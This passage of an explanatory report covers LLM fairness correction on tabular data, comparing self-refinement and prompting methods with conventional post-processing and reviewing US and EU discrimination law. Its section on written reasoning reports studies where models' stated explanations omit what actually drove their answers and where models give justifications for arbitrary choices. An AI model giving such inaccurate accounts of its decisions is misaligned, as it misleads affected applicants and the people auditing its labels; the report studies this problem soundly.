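| Adversarial training | 0.841 | 0.048 | 0.218 | 54% | 0.75 |
| Ensemble (MAAT) | 0.844 | 0.102 | 0.060 | 50% | 0.45 |
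| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 0.768 | 0.262 | 0.179 | 76% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 16 high-earning women | 0.797 | 0.128 | 0.057 | 58% | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini, examples from a genetic search | 0.817 | 0.088 | 0.028 | 36% | 0.35 |

Reject option classification, which relabels people near the boundary according to their group, cut the gap from 0.181 to 0.036. Accuracy fell from 0.849 to 0.776, about as much as with self-refinement on the same dataset, so correcting in code doesn't by itself prevent a large loss. But much of this loss may have little to do with fairness. The corrected predictors found far more of the high earners and wrongly labelled more low earners as high earners. This suggests that the software was maximising the average of T and N, which weights the two classes equally, instead of overall accuracy.

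Adversarial training got fairly close to parity with almost no loss of accuracy. It trains the predictor against a second model, which is trained to infer each person's sex from the predictions. It was about 11 points more accurate than self-refined Claude but further from parity. This comparison is only rough, because the test samples and columns differed and the conventional predictors were trained on labelled records of more than 30,000 people.

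Both methods widened the equal-opportunity gap, which is unsurprising because parity conflicts with equalized odds on Adult. Women's true positive rate probably started below men's and ended above it, but the published gaps are absolute values, so they don't show which group had the higher rate.

The genetic search, which looks for sets of examples that do well on both accuracy and fairness, seems to be the best prompting method judged only by accuracy and the two gaps. But it labelled far fewer people as high earners, which shrinks any gap. The gap alone doesn't show that, by the estimate above, women still received the positive label at only about 35% of the men's rate, no better than with no examples.

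On COMPAS by sex, reject option classification cut the gap from 0.284 to 0.057 and left accuracy at about 0.65. The original predictors were much less certain than on Adult, so the average flip lost less accuracy. On the credit table by sex, where the original gap was only 0.021, the method widened it to 0.027 and lost 2.6 points of accuracy. As with self-refinement, there was little to gain where the gap was already small.

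Averaged over all six tasks, the conventional methods had a 48% smaller gap in selection rates and 11% higher accuracy than the prompting methods. They were significantly better in 13 of 18 fairness comparisons and 20 of 24 comparisons of predictive performance. *Investigating the Fairness of Large Language Models for Predictions on Tabular Data*, an early version of *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, similarly found that language models' fairness gaps stayed larger than those of conventional predictors, even after fine-tuning or with examples in the prompt.

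The eight prompting methods did not include self-refinement. The conventional side also had better predictors before any correction. The study therefore shows which complete system works better, but it can't separate the quality of the correction from the quality of the predictor. To do that, researchers would need to have a language model and a program each correct the same set of the model's predictions, then compare the results at the same parity ratio.

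### Stronger models, more training data and balanced tests

The table covers the four stronger models that Li and colleagues tried on the Adult dataset. It compares each model's results by sex when the prompt contains no examples with its average over the eight prompting methods.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.833 → 0.750 | 0.262 → 0.207 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 0.824 → 0.758 | 0.250 → 0.231 |
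| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.750 → 0.752 | 0.445 → 0.156 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.777 → 0.804 | 0.290 → 0.246 |

The eight conventional methods averaged an accuracy of 0.834 and a gap of 0.108, so stronger models did not change the ranking. Across both sex and race, the conventional methods were significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. The averages somewhat understate the language models' performance because they include label flipping, a crude method that deliberately mislabels some examples. It reduced GPT-5's accuracy to 0.536 in the race experiment. In the sex experiment, one version of the genetic search with GPT-5 reached an accuracy of 0.827 but still left a gap of 0.163.

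Qwen3-Max-Thinking's reasoning did not help much here. This is weak evidence about self-refinement, because the prompts asked the model to label a person, not to count and revise.

The conventional methods also had far more labelled data than the language models, which were given only 16 examples in a prompt. To remove this advantage, Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B on the full training sets. On Adult by sex, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini reached 0.871 accuracy with a gap of 0.168. Altering the training data with FairMask, a conventional method, before fine-tuning gave 0.867 accuracy and a gap of 0.133. The fine-tuned models were often more accurate than the conventional predictors, but they were not significantly fairer in any of the 18 comparisons. Fine-tuning cost about $8 and took about an hour per task and method.

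Earlier results for prompting had looked better. *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning* (2024) reported that adding minority-group examples greatly improved fairness without reducing accuracy. When Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini with groups defined by sex, this held on the Adult dataset but not on the credit table. There, a prompt with 16 examples of women, half of them with the favourable label, lowered accuracy from 0.779 to 0.628.

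Balanced test sets explain part of the difference. Averaged over the eight prompting methods and the version with no examples, the gap on Adult by sex was 0.074 on a balanced sample of 512 people and 0.162 on a random one. By race, it was 0.057 and 0.115. The selection-rate formula from the first section shows why. In a balanced sample, half of each group is truly positive, so the difference in selection rates is

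½ × (difference in TPR) + ½ × (difference in FPR).

Balancing the sample removes any demographic parity gap that comes from a real difference in outcomes between the groups, leaving only the gap caused by differences in error rates. Consistent with this, GPT-4o-mini's published gap with no examples was 0.143, exactly the average of its two error-rate gaps. A balanced test is therefore a poor guide to demographic parity in a real population, where groups often differ in recorded outcomes.

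### Models that use tools

In a hybrid system, the language model decides what to do and ordinary software does the calculations. *FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one for users without expertise in fairness methods. After the user uploads a table, the model suggests which columns are sensitive, which outcome to predict, and which fairness measure and correction method to use. The user can overrule any of these suggestions. The software then prepares the data, trains a conventional predictor with the chosen method, such as reject option classification, and tunes it until the fairness gap is close to a target.

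Dai and colleagues tested the hybrid approach on Adult with a target gap of 0.05 and five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. With a method that builds the fairness limit into training, the choice of language model made almost no difference, presumably because the same algorithm did the correcting each time. Accuracy was between 0.842 and 0.844, and the gap was between 0.048 and 0.054. The choice of model mattered more with adversarial training. Accuracy on Adult ranged from 0.818 to 0.839, and on a table of law students it was about 0.90 for four of the models and 0.725 for Gemini 2.0.

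The system needs a large labelled table, so it can't replace self-refinement for a user without labels. Its results also don't show how much the language model contributed, because an expert could have run the same algorithms without it.

*Talking Trees* (Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model a larger role. GPT-5 receives labelled data and Python tools for building a decision tree, a predictor made of yes-or-no splits. It adds or removes branches, checks the effect on the data and tries again, for up to 20 rounds. The finished tree then makes all the predictions without the language model. Building a tree takes at most ten minutes and costs at most 30 cents.

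For the fairness test, Yakushev and colleagues added a request to adjust for gender bias but did not set a numerical target. On Adult, this clearly reduced both the gap in selection rates and the equal-opportunity gap. AUC fell somewhat but stayed above that of an ordinary decision tree. The researchers call this a coarse first exploration of fairness. The method avoids one weakness of self-refinement because every person goes through the same tree, so nobody's label depends on who else is in the batch.

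The repeated checks seem important. When GPT-5 had to produce a tree in a single answer, AUC on a dataset about fitness classes fell from 0.818 to 0.692. That experiment didn't involve fairness, but it is a reason to give a model measured results between revisions instead of asking it to correct everything at once.

Chhikara, Ghosh and Chakraborty (2025), in *SMITE*, used code to choose the prompt and left the predictions to the language model. Their method labels people in batches of 20:

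1. For each person in the batch, find the 15 most similar labelled people of the same sex.
2. Set the closest one aside as a stand-in, and use some of the others as examples in the prompt.
3. Have the model label the 20 stand-ins, and score the result as 0.5 × error rate + 0.5 × gap in selection rates.
4. Add another example where the current ones work worst, and repeat for ten rounds.
5. Label the real batch with the examples that scored best.

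On Adult, this cut GPT-4o-mini's gap from 0.302 to 0.133 and raised its accuracy from 0.711 to 0.740. Random examples gave the same accuracy with a gap of 0.172, so the search removed only about 4 points of the gap. For Llama 3 70B, the gap fell from 0.228 to 0.148, and accuracy rose from 0.728 to 0.758. But the average distance of its parity ratio from 1 grew from 0.359 to 0.404, so the gap and the ratio again gave conflicting results.

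Chhikara and colleagues' program counts the labels, so it avoids the model's counting errors, but the small batches remain a problem. If 12 men and 8 women have the same long-run selection rate of 0.3, the gap between the two groups' selection rates among the stand-ins has a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, so the program will often choose examples because of a chance gap. The search is also slow, because the published algorithm has the model label the stand-ins 210 times before it labels the real batch.

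Fair-CCD (2026) acts later, while the model is producing its answer. Neither method guarantees parity in the finished batch, but a program can still adjust the labels afterwards. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* suggests using prompting to reduce the disparity and then a fairness algorithm to remove what is left.

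## The people whose labels are flipped: individual fairness, explanation and law

Every method of reaching parity, whether in a prompt or in code, gives some people a different label than they would otherwise have had. They may ask why this happened to them and not to someone just like them, and whether it was legal.

### Identical records, different batches

Two women with the same record can end up with different labels because they are in different batches. Suppose the model gives each a 45% chance of being positive, so it first labels both negative. The first woman is in the running example's batch, where the gap is 25 points. She is one of the four negative-labelled women most likely to be positive, so the model changes her label to positive. In the second woman's batch, 12 of 24 men and 7 of 16 women have positive labels. That gap is only about 6 points, so the model changes nothing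 and she stays negative. She could also have stayed negative in a batch with a 25-point gap if four other negative-labelled women there had a 48% chance.

The individual fairness condition of Dwork and colleagues requires that two women with identical records have exactly the same chances. Cherepanova and colleagues admit that self-refinement can't guarantee similar predictions for similar people, because the correction step is "at odds with notions of individual fairness".

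If the user assigns people to batches at random, the flips can be defended on technical grounds, because the condition is about probabilities and both women have the same chance of a flip before the draw. With long-run selection rates of 0.50 for men and 0.25 for women, about three quarters of batches exceed the threshold, so a woman whom the model would raise in any corrected batch has roughly a three-in-four chance of a flip. But real batches are more likely to follow the order of arrival or the branch where people applied, and the chances then differ between batches for reasons unrelated to merit.

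Random batches also don't ensure the same label for a man and a woman whose records differ only in sex. Neither does any other correction by group, including the most accurate one, which sets a separate cut-off for each group. If the cut-off is 0.60 for men and 0.35 for women, a man who scores 0.45 gets the negative label and a woman with the same score gets the positive one. Even a single cut-off for everybody can give different labels to people who score 0.499 and 0.501. Dwork and colleagues accepted some of this unequal treatment when they considered how to impose parity. They relaxed their condition between groups but kept it within each group.

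Group cut-offs come close to that compromise. Two women with the same score always get the same label, and the user can publish the cut-off in advance. Batch correction offers neither, because a woman's label depends on who else is in her prompt. A batch of 40 men has no gap to close, so no labels change. In a batch of 38 men, 19 of them positive, and 2 women, both negative, the gap is 50 points, and raising one woman closes it exactly. The model would have to pick one of the two women even if each had only a 10% chance of being positive. Whoever controls the order of the records can therefore influence the outcomes without editing any of them.

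The label may also depend on the run. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) re-scored CVs after changing details that indicated the candidate's demographic group. The shortlists changed about as much as they did when the researchers simply reran the model, and for GPT-6.1 Sol they changed less than on a rerun. The study didn't involve batch correction, but reruns probably change the labels of borderline people most often. A user could make labels depend less on the batch and the run by putting each person in several different batches and taking the majority label, at several times the cost.

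### What the written reasoning can document

In self-refinement, the model can write out its reasoning before it gives the revised labels, and this text appears to explain the changes. Part of it is easy to check, because anyone with both sets of labels can recompute the selection rates and count the flips.

The choice of person is harder to check. The example prompt doesn't ask for a reason, so the user would have to request one. Suppose the model then writes that it raised individual 17 because her degree and 45-hour week put her close to the line. That explanation could be true and still leave out the decisive facts that she is a woman and that women were behind in her batch.

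A model's written reasoning can also misstate what drove its answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the answer options in a prompt's solved examples so that the right answer was always A. Models shifted towards A on new questions, and their explanations didn't mention the pattern. Tan and colleagues cite this work to explain why they tested hiring prompts both with and without a written rationale. But their comparison measures whether writing a rationale changes the decisions, and a rationale can do that without describing what caused them.

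*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) tests a situation closer to that of a borderline person. Models compared equally qualified candidates and were free to abstain. When the CVs included demographic information, most models arbitrarily chose more than 10% of candidates over an equally qualified one. The researchers suspect this happens because models are trained to answer questions decisively. The models also wrote brief justifications, but qualifications cannot explain a choice between equally qualified candidates. Self-refinement forces choices of this kind, because it asks the model to pick a few people from a group of near-equals and doesn't let it abstain.

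No known study has tested whether a model's stated reasons for flipping labels are the real ones. A simple test would be to rerun the batch with individual 17's degree removed, then with her sex changed, then with her record moved to another place in the list. If the model still flips her label without the degree, the degree was not necessary. Each version would need several runs, because the model's choice may vary even when the input is the same. A program that applies cut-offs needs no such test, because it can log the person's score, group and cut-off. These fully account for the flip, although the score itself still comes from the model.

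### Employment law in the United States

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of their group, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages one group more than another. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both in employment. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a practice is unlawful if it excludes Black workers and cannot be shown to relate to job performance, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

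Four federal agencies later adopted joint guidelines on employee selection, reproduced in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Under their four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate (a parity ratio of 0.8) as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines allow for differences that rest on small numbers and are not statistically significant, as is the case in many batches of 40.

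The 15-point threshold in the direct test guarantees a ratio of at least 0.8 only when the leading group's rate is at least 75%. The ratio also depends on how an auditor groups the applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a study of hiring models from the vendor pymetrics, reports it both for each position and in aggregate. A batch corresponds to neither unless it contains all the applicants for one job.

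An employer whose ratio is too low cannot legally raise some women's results until it passes. Title VII, as printed in the U.S. Code (2011), forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-off scores or "otherwise alter the results of" employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Before Congress enacted this ban in 1991, the Labor and Justice Departments had reached opposite conclusions about adjusting test scores within groups, according to the National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law*. One such adjustment ranks each applicant by percentile within their own group. An employer who then takes the top 30% of each group gets equal selection rates, so the practice was an early form of post-processing for demographic parity.

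The ban arguably covers a language model's labels if an employer uses them to choose candidates, because the model's assessment can naturally be called an employment-related test and a flip alters its result. The employer could reply that reading a CV is not a test, or that the first-stage labels are only a draft. Even if either reply succeeded, the employer could still be liable under the next clause of the statute, which makes it unlawful for sex to be a motivating factor in an employment practice, whether or not a test is involved. Self-refinement openly uses sex to decide which labels to change. No court is known to have ruled on a case of this kind.

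### Credit, and the federal retreat from disparate impact

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by sex, among other traits. Regulation B, which implements the act, also forbids lenders to consider an applicant's sex, with limited exceptions. An American lender that used a prompt like the one for German Credit, which states each customer's sex, would therefore have a legal problem even before the model corrected any predictions.

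Regulation B also requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. Suppose a man is denied a loan because the model lowered three men's labels, including his, to equalise outcomes for men and women in a batch. An accurate explanation would have to mention his sex, so the lender's notice would be either incomplete or an admission of disparate treatment.

Special purpose credit programmes used to offer one way around this, because they let lenders direct credit to disadvantaged groups. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that stops creditors from defining these programmes by race, colour, national origin or sex. The consumer-law group NCLC says the rule practically eliminates for-profit lenders' programmes. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule also states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact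 liability.

According to Financial Services Perspectives (2026), the Bureau reasoned that the Act has no language about effects and that legislative history alone could not make up for that omission. Disparate treatment remains unlawful, and the Bureau will still treat a neutral criterion as intentional discrimination if a lender adopts it as a proxy for a protected trait. The rule does not affect the Fair Housing Act or state laws. Fair housing groups sued in May 2026, but Consumer Finance Monitor reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. The rule took effect on 21 July, and briefing will run into January 2027.

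Other agencies have also moved away from disparate-impact enforcement since an executive order of April 2025 made it a low priority. The Federal Trade Commission has given up disparate-impact cases, arguing that they effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, as reported in Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are probably the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

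None of this repeals Title VII, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves. But federal agencies now put less pressure on companies to close a gap, and companies still may not close it by treating people differently based on sex.

### Positive action and sensitive data in the European Union

European Union law prohibits sex discrimination but allows some positive action, meaning measures that help an under-represented sex. The Court of Justice has limited such measures in employment. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that gave women automatic preference over equally qualified men. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted such a preference because the rule allowed for an objective assessment of each candidate. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a preference for candidates who were sufficiently qualified but less qualified than their rivals.

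A correction that raises women's labels until the rates match looks much more like the rule in *Kalanke* than the one in *Marschall*. It might be easier to defend if the model only identified near-ties and a person then considered both candidates. If the model runs out of near-ties and raises the labels of women with a much lower chance, as it may have done on Adult, the objection in *Abrahamsson* also applies.

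The AI Act, by contrast, addresses whether a company may use sensitive data to look for bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and describes bias detection and correction as a substantial public interest. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could use sensitive data this way. *Article 4a* of the Act extends the permission to companies that deploy those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems, if the bias could cause unlawful discrimination or similar harm. The article doesn't oblige anyone to correct bias, and the use of sensitive data must be "strictly necessary". Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the European Commission had proposed requiring only that the use be necessary, and that the Council and Parliament raised the standard.

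Sex is not on the list of sensitive categories, which includes ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. A company that corrects by gender therefore doesn't need Article 4a, although ordinary data-protection rules still apply. A company that corrects by race does need it, and several of its conditions fit self-refinement badly:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be unable to do the job.
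- Other parties must not receive or access the sensitive data. Sending a batch to a commercial model's servers may break this condition, depending on whether the law counts the model's provider as another party.
- The company must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. If the model's reasoning mentions people's race, the company can't simply keep that text as an explanation.

A program on the company's own computers could hold the race column and adjust the labels without showing race to the model. This makes it harder to argue that putting race in the prompt is strictly necessary.

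According to the privacy association IAPP, supporters of such permissions argue that companies struggle to detect discrimination without the data. Critics respond that storing the data creates its own risks, and that having it does not guarantee that anyone can build a non-discriminatory system.

The AI Act's main obligations for high-risk systems in employment and access to essential services will apply from 2 December 2027. The permission to use sensitive data applies earlier, partly so that providers can prepare.

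### Discrimination or repair

The argument that flipping labels by sex is unlawful is based on how it treats individuals. A man with a 55% chance loses his positive label when a woman with the same record would have kept hers. The model changed his label because of his sex, and the aim of equalising the two groups doesn't change that. Where places are limited, raising a woman's label has a similar effect, because someone else loses a place.

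The opposing argument is that the first label was not a neutral starting point. Suppose a woman's true chance is 55%, but the model scores women 10 points too low and gives her 45%. She misses the positive label because of her sex, and flipping the label gives her the one an accurate predictor would have given her. *Griggs* supports the view that employers should not rely on a selection method that excludes a group without measuring ability, and Article 4a expressly provides for correcting bias as well as detecting it.

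The case for flipping labels depends largely on whether the gap comes from the model's errors or from differences in the recorded outcomes. The user can't tell which from selection rates. To show that the flips correct an error, the user would need evidence that the model's scores are too low for women, which requires records of people whose outcomes are known. Self-refinement is meant for users who have few or no such records, so the users most likely to choose it will have little or no evidence that the flips correct errors.

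The timing of the correction also matters. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than Black firefighters. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. But the Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to everyone. Self-refinement changes particular people's results after the model has assessed them, which is closer to what New Haven did. Rewriting the task guidance and testing it on past records, before any applicant is assessed, is closer to designing a fair test.

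European law leaves a similar gap. *Processing special categories of personal data* (2026) asks whether the AI Act's earlier permission for high-risk providers was itself a positive action measure. Article 4a permits the use of data but does not authorise a company to give two people different outcomes because of their group. A company could stay within the clearer part of the permission by having the model or a program compute the selection rates without changing any labels, and examining the predictor if the rates differ widely.
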